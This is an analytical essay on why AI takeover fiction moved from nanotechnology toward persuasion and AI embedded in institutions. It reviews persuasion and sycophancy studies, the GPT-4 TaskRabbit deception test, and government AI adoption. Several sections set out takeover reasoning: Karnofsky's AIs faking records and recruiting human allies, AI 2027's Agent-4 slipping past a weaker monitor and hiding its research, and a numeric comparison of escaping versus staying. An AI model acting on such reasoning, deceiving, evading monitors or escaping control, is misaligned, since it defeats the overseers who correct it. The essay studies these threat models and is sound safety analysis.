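If writers did replace nanotechnology because readers objected, those readers might fairly ask whether the danger was ever as certain as the writers had claimed. A commenter on the 2023 review gave the analogy of Alice, who keeps saying that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows her that the boilers are fine, she says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. She could be right, but her listeners should now be at least a little less worried.

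Somebody replied that Alice's real theory was that a saboteur was on board. The boilers were just one example of what he might do, so finding them sound is almost no evidence about whether he will succeed. The first commenter answered that if people who believe in the saboteur offered their ten best examples and all ten failed, everyone should surely be less worried, so a single failure should make them less worried by some smaller amount.

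The first commenter is right that doubts about nanotechnology must lower the AI's chance of having a working route by more than zero, but the drop may be tiny if the other routes are good enough. Suppose a reader gives nanotechnology a 60% chance of working and all the other routes together a 50% chance, independently. The chance that at least one works is then 80%. If the reader reads bhauth and cuts nanotechnology to 5%, the total falls to about 53%. But if the other routes had a 95% chance, the same cut would lower the total only from 98% to about 95%.

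Yudkowsky believes something like the second set of numbers. A reader who learned about takeover stories from *AGI Ruin*, and has seen only one route described in any detail, has more reason to start from the first set.

### An argument without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky tries to show in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the other routes would be enough for AI to defeat humanity. He writes for people who find the idea of AI going to war with humans comical. He assumes that AI systems, for whatever reason, want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate with each other, then asks whether they could succeed. He uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody, not merely "subtly manipulate" people.

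Karnofsky first summarises Bostrom's list of superhuman abilities, which he thinks many readers will find convincing. He then sets the list aside and assumes AIs that are only about as capable as humans and have no bodies, but can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer.

The AIs' advantage is in numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that a developer who trained the first human-level AI around 2036 could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

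People could still switch the computers off, so the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories safely. He suggests several ways they could get one.

- They could recruit human allies with deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies would rent the servers and buy the land, so everything would officially belong to a human.
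- They could exploit security holes in their own company's computers and fake the records, so that they seemed to be hard at work for the company while they were really working for themselves.
- If they were already running military drones, they could defend some territory, or offer a government their help in exchange for protection.

From their headquarters, the AIs could develop biological weapons, build robots and break into other people's equipment. They might also make the headquarters dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small countries today.

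The plot passes the removal test for persuasion, hacking and biology because none of these AIs is better than a capable human at any of the three. They make up for this with numbers, so a reader who wanted to attack the argument would do better to question whether there would be hundreds of millions of copies or whether they would all cooperate.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay partly supports this explanation, because he excludes superhuman manipulation as well as superhuman technology. *AI 2027* also leaves superpersuasion out of its plot. Writers who wanted only to avoid nanotechnology could have replaced it with superhuman manipulation. A general wish to avoid unproven abilities therefore better explains why AIs in recent stories use ordinary persuasion. But ordinary persuasion is only one of the methods that remain in Karnofsky's essay, and he gives it no special importance.

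### What the explanation predicts

A writer who gives up nanotechnology could still use viruses, drones or hacking, which all exist, so physics gives no reason to prefer persuasion. In Clymer's story, U3 relies mainly on hacking, war and disease. Some of its pathogens are mirror life, which nobody has made yet, so Clymer can't have been avoiding every technology that doesn't exist.

AI in Context's video retelling of Sable's story offers some indirect evidence. AI in Context gives two reasons for most of its changes: it had to simplify the story to fit it and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes, and it wanted its AI to resemble current systems. It cites simplicity for seven of the eight main changes and similarity to current AI for six. It says it doesn't consider the book's choices unrealistic, but wanted viewers to see that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous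 enough.

That is close to the motive the explanation needs, but the list does not mention nanotechnology. The changes show that these makers preferred familiar AI technology to speculative kinds, but it is only a guess that they felt the same way about nanotechnology.

The reading list that 80,000 Hours published with the video has a section on how realistic the Sable story is. It lists works on self-improving AI, biological risk, resistance to shutdown and scheming. The video's makers drew their evidence for a physical threat from biology. No title in the section mentions nanotechnology, which fits the explanation, but none mentions persuasion either.

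Persuasion could more plausibly replace nanotechnology as a source of labor, because an AI without molecular machines has to keep people working for it. The explanation predicts that need, but not that people will like the AI or take its advice. The commenter's workforce serves the AI in exchange for medicine, and the workers in *AI 2027*'s special economic zones come for the pay. Avoiding disputed physics doesn't explain why the committee in *AI 2027* is delighted with Agent-5.

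The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Moriarty published his criticism in 2004, the same year that Drexler said molecular manufacturing didn't need self-copying machines, yet Yudkowsky still used such machines in 2008 and 2022. If doubts about the physics were enough to push nanotechnology out of takeover stories, they should have done so long before 2024. The audience has plausibly changed since then, and a story for officials and the general public has to satisfy people who never read Drexler as teenagers. A commenter on bhauth's post thought Yudkowsky's scenarios were harder to convey to outsiders than slower ones in which society comes to depend on AI. If so, nanotechnology dropped out when it did because the readers changed, and the disputed chemistry explains only what those readers objected to.

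Sable's story fits this explanation least well, because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it for a general audience after these arguments and still ended it with molecular machines. But they moved the machines to the end, so a reader who rejects nanotechnology can still accept the earlier parts of the takeover. They could have done this to avoid chemists' objections, though they say they chose the plot because they wanted a slow and comprehensible story.

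## Second explanation: chat assistants reach, persuade and please very many people

Doubts about the physics might explain why writers drop nanomachines, but not why people in the newer plots like and trust the AI so much. A simpler reason may be that writers and readers now talk to AI systems themselves. Nobody has invented molecular machines, but an AI could influence people through conversation in a product they already use every day.

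The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's AI-box game was on guard from the start, whereas people who use a chat assistant begin the conversation themselves, usually because they want help. If the assistant can also change their minds, and they enjoy talking to it enough to come back, a writer needs to invent very little for a story about AI takeover by persuasion.

### Who talks to chat assistants, and about what

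In December 2026, OpenAI said that more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Over 100 million people were paying for it. In *OpenAI*, an interview with one of the company's product leads, Kantrowitz reports that 250 million people a week use its voice features, which include dictation.

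People mostly ask ChatGPT for practical things. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify about a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, which gave them access to data that outsiders don't have. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, was the most common use. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, while only 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection.

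Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If the 1.9% share was the same that month, it still amounted to around 50 million messages a day about people's relationships and inner lives.

Personal use looks more common in surveys, which count people instead of messages. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, 20% used them for emotional support and 7% for companionship, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). These figures are compatible with the 1.9% share of messages, because someone who asks for comfort once a month and for recipes every day is counted in the survey but adds very little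 to that share.

About half of American adults still didn't use chatbots at all in February 2026, and 24% used them daily, according to Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). In a later Pew survey, 39% of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help, according to a summary in Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026).

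OpenAI has also started selling assistants that act without being asked. Mediasat describes agents called "dots", which watch a user's email and calendar, point out changes the user may have missed and browse websites on their own. They can also pay for things, but the user has to confirm every payment. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in their note about shopping, expect people to give up this kind of confirmation once the AI has been reliable for a while.

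A huge audience would help some fictional AIs more than others. If one person in a million would do something reckless because a chatbot asked, an AI talking to 1.2 billion people would find about 1,200 of them. Sable recruits its isolated friends and cult members in roughly this way. Agent-5 needs a large audience much less, because its most important listeners are ten committee members and some senior officials. ChatGPT's popularity could therefore have made an AI like Agent-5 easier to imagine, but the plot of *AI 2027* doesn't depend on the AI being popular.

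### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known real example of an AI deceiving a stranger resembles the mail-order protein story more than either of these. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get past a captcha, a puzzle websites use to block bots. GPT-4 asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

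The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told this story on two American television programmes and in the *New York Times* as proof that AI can already manipulate people. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares his version with the transcripts and calls it "wildly misleading". The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and said it already had a TaskRabbit account. They gave it a false name, Mary Brown, and a credit card. They dealt with the worker on its behalf, and when GPT-4 lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. OpenAI's published account left out the prompts and the help, so Harari's version closely matches what the company had written.

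This criticism is right that GPT-4 didn't come up with the plan to hire somebody, and that the test is no evidence that it wanted anything. Quanta Magazine's essay is less convincing about the lie. It points out that the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor sight, so a language model would naturally produce that excuse for Mary Brown. GPT-4 may well have arrived at the excuse that way, but the worker still believed it, and a misaligned AI could use it too.

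The test therefore shows that, with help, a model could already manage the least demanding kind of persuasion in a takeover story. The worker did one errand for a fee, like the man with the beaker, and any human fraudster could have told the same lie. When the essay's author hired her own TaskRabbit worker to fill in a web form, he phoned her to check that she wasn't an AI, though a phone call is a weaker check now that assistants can speak.

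Harari's retelling is some evidence for this explanation. When he told the story on *The Daily Show*, the audience gasped, and they could follow it without knowing the chemistry behind nanotechnology. A writer who wants to reach the same audience therefore has good reason to start from a chatbot that lies.

### How far one conversation moves people

An anecdote about one worker can't show how persuasive these systems are on average. To measure that, researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after they talk to an AI. A control group gives the same ratings but doesn't have a persuasive conversation. If the first group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 48, the effect is 10 points. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 and the rest not at all.

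One study recruited over 2,300 Americans in the late summer of 2024 and had them talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. Chatbots had little effect on voters who already agreed with them. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* that discusses the study. Four points of warmth towards a candidate aren't the same as 4% of votes, so the chatbot's lead over advertising is smaller than the difference between the two figures.

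*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), from the largest of these projects, a British one, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. In two of the experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word persuasive message. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

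The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by about 16 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by about 26.

These experiments cast doubt on how well tailored messages work, a common device in the fiction that Clippy uses on presidents and Prometheus on voters. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models information about the person they were talking to, or trained them on such information, persuasion never increased by more than one point. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did no better than facts, and some of these techniques did worse than the plain instruction. Private information might help more in persuading a president than age and party do in persuading a survey participant, but nobody has shown this on the scale of these experiments.

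*Artificial Influence* (2023) argued that AI might out-persuade people because it never gets tired, costs little to run and can write many possible replies before choosing the most persuasive. Hackenburg's team also tested the last of these ideas, using a system that picked from at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. It added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of freely available models, but only about 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones. The team suspects that the commercial models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

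### Faster than a champion debater

Showing that a system is superpersuasive requires comparing it with skilled humans, who might change a crowd's opinion just as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The charity fundraising experiment in Clark's newsletter was the last part of this research.

In the earlier parts, British participants discussed one of ten policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human, and weren't told which. Some of the humans were ordinary online workers, and others had finished near the top of a tournament that began with 1,154 people. Another group was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last group was 19 professional canvassers,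 who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead in that row comes from the round of the experiment that included the coached debaters.

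The AI won mainly because it wrote more than the debaters, and faster. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

This makes the removal test ambiguous, as it was for Clippy. The AI in this experiment was no better than a very good human when judged on a single sentence, but over a 14-minute conversation it did better than all 275 people whose results the researchers estimated individually. A writer who gives an AI the skills of a typical corporate lobbyist but lets it answer instantly and at length may be giving it more than a lobbyist's influence.

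Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The correlation between how many inaccurate claims a persuader made and whether the other person felt lied to was just 0.05. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, but that doesn't give an AI much reason to lie. When researchers told one model to make up information in the 2025 experiments, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An AI like Agent-5, which prefers true evidence that supports its case, would lose little by being honest most of the time.

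### From opinions to costly actions

Sceptics can fairly object that these participants lost nothing by moving a slider. Most probably had no strong feelings about the policy, and no colleague would hold the new opinion against them, whereas a general who puts an AI in charge of weapons risks his career and his country.

Some experiments have measured people's actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested 14,779 people and found that a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. In the charity experiment, participants who talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their £1 bonus than those who talked to canvassers. That estimate is from the paper's current version; Clark's account gives 10.8 points.

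So persuasion can change what people do as well as what they think, at least when the action takes little effort. But the petition study found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated, so the attitude experiments are a poor guide to what an AI could get people to do. A developer who measured only how far its model moved opinions could miss that the model was unusually good at getting signatures, or could worry too much about a model that changed opinions but got few signatures.

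The effects also fade. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed people who had talked to AIs, debaters or canvassers about policy, mostly about ten months earlier. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to too little to detect. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

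The setting was artificial too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they paid participants to have long text conversations with strangers, and that people might not sit through so much argument without pay. An adviser the listener already knows might be more persuasive than the AI. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the American election study knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so its effect in a real campaign is unclear.

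Some of these objections weaken the case for mass propaganda more than the case for Agent-5. It is hard to get voters to spend 14 minutes arguing with a machine about housing policy, but the officials in *AI 2027* choose to talk to Agent-5 for hours a day because it does their work. They talk to it again the next morning, so they don't have ten months to forget what it told them. It is also the adviser they know and trust. The researchers list repeated conversations as a question for future work. The experiments greatly understate what a daily assistant could do if the effects of separate conversations add up, but overstate it if people get used to the assistant's arguments and stop listening.

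### A million voters and one chief executive

Even a lasting shift of a few points has very different effects in a referendum and in an office. Suppose an AI talks to a million voters before a referendum and persuades 1% of them to switch from no to yes. Those 10,000 people narrow the gap by 20,000 votes, because each one takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. This could decide a close referendum, and failing to persuade the other 990,000 people does the AI no harm.

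Suppose the AI at the freight company has permission to sign contracts, and the chief executive reconsiders this on the first of every month. The AI needs the permission for a year, and a single failure to reassure him ends its plan, however many voters it could have won over in the meantime. If it has a 90% chance of reassuring him each time, it has only about a 28% chance of getting through all 12 reviews. To have a 90% chance of lasting the year, it needs a little more than a 99% chance of success at each review.

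This example treats the reviews as independent, which probably understates the AI's chance of being approved each time. A chief executive who has approved something 11 times will usually approve it again without much thought, and he may stop holding the reviews. But in that case, habit and good results are keeping the AI in place, rather than persuasion. The experiments measure how much an AI can change someone's mind in one sitting, while the plot depends on someone not changing his mind for a year.

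Persuasion experiments make stories about an AI manipulating an election or finding a few thousand helpers online more believable. They do much less to explain why a small group of powerful people would keep trusting an AI after someone had warned them about it, which is the weakest point in the case from these experiments. The pleasure people take in talking to these systems might explain that trust.

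### How training for approval produces flattery

Sycophancy can be an unintended result of the way developers train a model to be helpful. This training usually starts with a system that has learned to predict text.

1. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same question and asks people which one they prefer.
2. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences and give every answer a score.
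3. It trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference along with their others. The third step can then make it much stronger. In a common version of the method, the reward model scores answers so that the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. If 60% prefer the agreeable answer, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and its score is about 0.4 higher.

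Training multiplies the assistant's odds of giving the agreeable answer by *e* raised to that difference divided by β, a number that controls how closely the assistant must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds go up by a factor of about 58. An assistant that agreed half the time before training now agrees about 98% of the time, even though four people in ten preferred the other answer. This calculation simplifies real training, where other preferences, such as a liking for correct answers, push in the opposite direction.

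Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the data that developers use for such training. They found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one.

### The GPT-4o update

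On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the new version praised almost anything they told it, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company wrote that, besides flattering people, the model had tried to please them by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It thought this signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

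The trial users' approval is worrying because it means a company can't find this fault by asking customers whether they are happy. Experiments have since found the same thing. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again.

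*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in politics. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as biased.

Some users became very attached to GPT-4o even without the withdrawn update. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers. People protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day, though given ChatGPT's size that is hundreds of thousands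 of people.

OpenAI briefly changed its plans because customers didn't want to lose GPT-4o. This didn't require any plan on GPT-4o's part. The officials in *AI 2027* feel much the same about Agent-5. Such attachment has limits, though. The protesters could complain and cancel their subscriptions, but they couldn't stop OpenAI from switching GPT-4o off six months later.

### Who follows whom

A takeover plot requires a model that can get users to follow its lead, and being good at going along with users, as a sycophantic model is, doesn't automatically bring that skill.

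Suppose the freight company's AI is a true sycophant. It suggests that the chief executive let it sign contracts without human approval. When he frowns, it immediately agrees that human approval is essential and compliments him on his caution. Such a system would be very bad at carrying out a conspiracy, because it would give up its plans whenever somebody looked unhappy.

Sycophancy also doesn't push people in the same direction. In the persuasion experiments, the AI argued for a fixed position, so people whose views shifted tended to shift the same way. A sycophantic assistant makes left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing. With a billion users, it could do great damage to politics without gaining any control over the result.

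Participants in the sycophancy experiments came to trust the flattering model more and to think it unbiased, and an AI with goals of its own could use that trust later. It might agree with a chief executive for a year about everything that didn't affect its goals. If he disliked its suggestion about contracts, it would drop the subject, as a sycophantic AI would, and bring it up again after the next good quarter. He couldn't tell from the conversations whether the AI was only sycophantic or had goals of its own.

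The experiments support only the first half of this. They show that people trust a model that agrees with them, but they don't test whether people would comply when it stops agreeing and makes a request. People might comply because of the trust it has built up. Or they might have trusted it only because it agreed with them, in which case the trust will disappear the first time it doesn't.

An assistant that is also very good at its job doesn't depend on flattery in this way, because its user has another reason to take its advice. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that one of her two big concerns was people trusting AI systems with things they shouldn't. Agent-5 needs the same kind of misplaced trust from the committee, though Mitchell rejects the idea that today's systems want to survive or take power.

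Chat assistants have therefore made it easy to believe that people will talk to an AI, enjoy it and often change their minds, as they do in the newer stories. The assistants' popularity does less to explain why anyone would give an AI a budget or an army. Most of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT every week have neither, so this part of the stories depends on the much smaller number who use AI to run companies and governments.

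## Third explanation: AI already works inside companies and governments

An AI that already does important work for a company or a government can gain power just by continuing to do that work. Its employer gives it passwords, data and computers, so it doesn't have to steal them. On this explanation, recent plots leave out the hacking because their AIs already have access. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario had to email an order to a laboratory to reach the physical world, and the AI in the AI-box game wasn't connected to anything. In the opening chapter of *AI 2027*, set in mid-2025, coding AIs already take instructions through their companies' messaging systems and make large changes to software on their own.

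An AI employee also has to win over far fewer people than a chatbot with a billion users. At one point in the story, the closed group around OpenBrain's most secret work consists of about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials. An AI that keeps the trust of most of them can manage without the public's trust. They would give it a budget or an army because it has done well with everything they gave it before.

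### Why Agent-4 doesn't escape

OpenBrain's managers get used to taking an AI's advice before any of their AIs is plotting against them. Agent-3 suggests how to divide up the company's resources and how to handle the government. Some people are wary of deferring to it, but they grow less wary as its short-term advice keeps turning out well. By the time the safety researchers want to stop using its successor, Agent-4, they can argue that the entire project depends on it. They mean this dependence as a warning, but it is also the main reason stopping would set the project back so far.

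Agent-4 is the first of these AIs to work deliberately against OpenBrain. It still doesn't try to leave its data centre, and *AI 2027* asks, "why would it?" As long as Agent-4 appears to share the company's goals, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including designing the next AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain this choice in a footnote. Earlier takeover scenarios often had misaligned AIs escape from their data centres. The two writers think an escape is possible but not the most likely course, because somebody would eventually notice it, and that drawback seems to outweigh the benefit. They also give three reasons why they might be wrong.

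- Agent-4 might find it hard to make its successor share its goals, in which case waiting to design one is a worse plan.
- Getting caught might not matter much. A company in a race might apply a hasty fix to the copies it still has, and the fix might not work.
- Copies outside the data centre could act faster and more aggressively, because they would no longer need human approval.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Agent-4 has a 60% chance of eventually taking control if it stays where it is. If it secretly copies itself elsewhere, there is a 50% chance that somebody notices. If nobody does, it keeps its job and also has copies outside human control, and its chance of taking control rises to 80%. If somebody does notice, its chance falls to 10%. Trying to escape therefore gives it a 45% chance overall, so it does better to stay.

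| What changes | Chance of control if it stays | Chance if it tries to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 45% |
| A successor is hard to align, so staying works only 40% of the time | 40% | 45% |
| Getting caught matters less, so it still wins 50% of the time | 60% | 65% |
| Free copies are certain to win unless somebody notices | 60% | 55% |

With these numbers, either of the first two reasons would change Agent-4's decision. The third wouldn't, because extra freedom doesn't help in the half of cases where somebody notices. Getting better at hiding could also change the decision. If nothing else changed, escaping would be the better choice once the chance of being noticed fell below about 29%. So the footnote depends heavily on how well an AI can hack unnoticed, even though it reads as an argument for leaving hacking out.

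The later scenario from AI Futures Project, in which Agent-4 does escape, is consistent with this. At first, Agent-4 treats copying itself to outside computers as a last resort, because that would leave it with little computing power, no excuse if caught and no powerful allies. Letting Chinese hackers steal it gives it computing power, an excuse and a powerful ally. It sends copies to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies only when China is about to freeze it too. By then it has almost nothing to gain by staying, so it has little to lose by being noticed.

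### Hacking from the inside

The AI in *AI 2027* does hack, but as part of its job. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, which seems sensible because Agent-4 is superhumanly good at hacking and China keeps trying to steal OpenBrain's models. Some copies of Agent-4 watch the network for suspicious traffic, others constantly attack it to find weaknesses, and others repair those weaknesses. With this job, Agent-4 doesn't need to break in, and it is the first to find out if anyone else has.

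OpenBrain has another AI check Agent-4's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if the company spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring, with a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, it can check a tenth of Agent-4's steps of computation. If the monitor chose steps at random and recognised every suspicious one it checked, an Agent-4 that needed 20 suspicious steps would have only about a 12% chance of completing them all undetected. Agent-4 gets much more past the monitor than this suggests because the monitor is less intelligent and often can't understand the steps it checks.

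Most of Agent-4's secret research is also hard to tell from its assigned research, because OpenBrain has asked it to work out how to give the next AI the right goals, and the same methods can be used to give that AI the wrong ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that it hides the rest with obfuscation "and perhaps even hacking in some cases". They think it could probably take control of some of the servers it runs on and decide what the human teams see on their screens. Agent-5 is more careful. It could show people faked code but considers the risk of detection too high, so it lets them read the real code, which they can't understand.

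In this plot, therefore, any hacking the AI does happens from inside the company, and the takeover doesn't depend on it. The AI's hacking skill matters more because it makes people want to employ the AI. Agent-4 gets the security job because it is a brilliant hacker, and Agent-5 offers the Oversight Committee untraceable cyberattacks on China, among other things. A writer who expects AI to become very good at hacking has a reason to expect companies and governments to employ it for that.

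### Having an AI, using it and needing it

The figures that real governments publish are a poor guide to how close they are to this. Staff may never open an AI tool that their government gives them, or they may use it every day and still do their jobs well when it breaks.

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, has done a lot to give its staff access to AI. In 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $800 million to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that it also signed an agreement with OpenAI that year to give about three million staff more access to language models. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a site where staff could use a version of Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 it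 added versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

More than 1.7 million people had used the site by then, out of a workforce of over 3 million, according to the department's announcement, which MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* summarises. This figure counts unique users since the launch, so it includes people who logged in only once.

Journalists have sometimes overstated such figures. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the site had 1.5 million daily users. About two weeks later, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total number of people who had ever used it at just under 1.7 million. If both figures were right, nearly nine in ten of those people would have been using the site every day. The 1.5 million is much more likely to have also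 been a count of everyone who had ever used the site.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told all staff to log in and build the tool into their work immediately. The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform* reports that he wanted AI in their "battle rhythm every single day". Some of the 1.7 million presumably logged in because of his instruction.

There is some evidence that staff use the site routinely. Pentagon officials told an audience that they use it to produce reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). BGR found that staff who spoke well of the site in its early months mentioned memos, slides and award paperwork, while others doubted that it could do much more. The department has cleared the site for sensitive but unclassified material, which makes it useful for a lot of office work. This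 is still a long way from *AI 2027*, in which AI runs the American military in 2028.

None of this measures whether officials rely on GenAI.mil. To find out, the department could turn it off for a week and see which work stopped. It could also record how often people change what the AI writes before they sign it. Even an official who logs in once a year is relying on the AI if she signs an AI-written report to Congress after reading only the summary, because she hasn't checked the pages she skipped.

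Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems for the government, has given AI models work that is closer to Agent-4's. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to look for faults in a test version of its own research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The government's Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar study.

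The models in this exercise spent two weeks searching a copy of the system for faults alongside AISI's own engineers, whereas Agent-4 guards the real network all the time. But if models find faults that a team of specialists had missed, it will be hard to argue against letting them search the real system next, and then repair what they find.

These examples are a partial answer to the complaint that the military in *AI 2027* comes to trust AI too quickly. More than half of a very large department tried a new tool within nine months, so a bureaucracy can move faster than one might expect. But a chat assistant for memos is easy to approve because mistakes do little harm and a person reads the result. The figures aren't evidence that generals would hand over weapons as quickly.

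### Dropping Claude

In 2026, the US government tried to drop an AI supplier it was already using, which is a better test of reliance on AI than any count of users.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that it must be free to use whatever it buys for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes these events.

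Two courts then reached opposite conclusions on separate legal grounds for the designation. On 27 August, a federal judge in California called it "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority said the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

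The department had begun removing Claude earlier in the year without waiting for the courts, and a government lawyer said it intended to finish by 30 September. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* explains that the California ruling didn't require the department to keep using Claude.

So officials can drop even a leading AI supplier, and can do so for reasons that a judge finds very poor. This counts against the idea that officials who use a good AI soon become unable to stop using it. A committee as combative as this administration might have dropped Agent-4 the day it read the memo.

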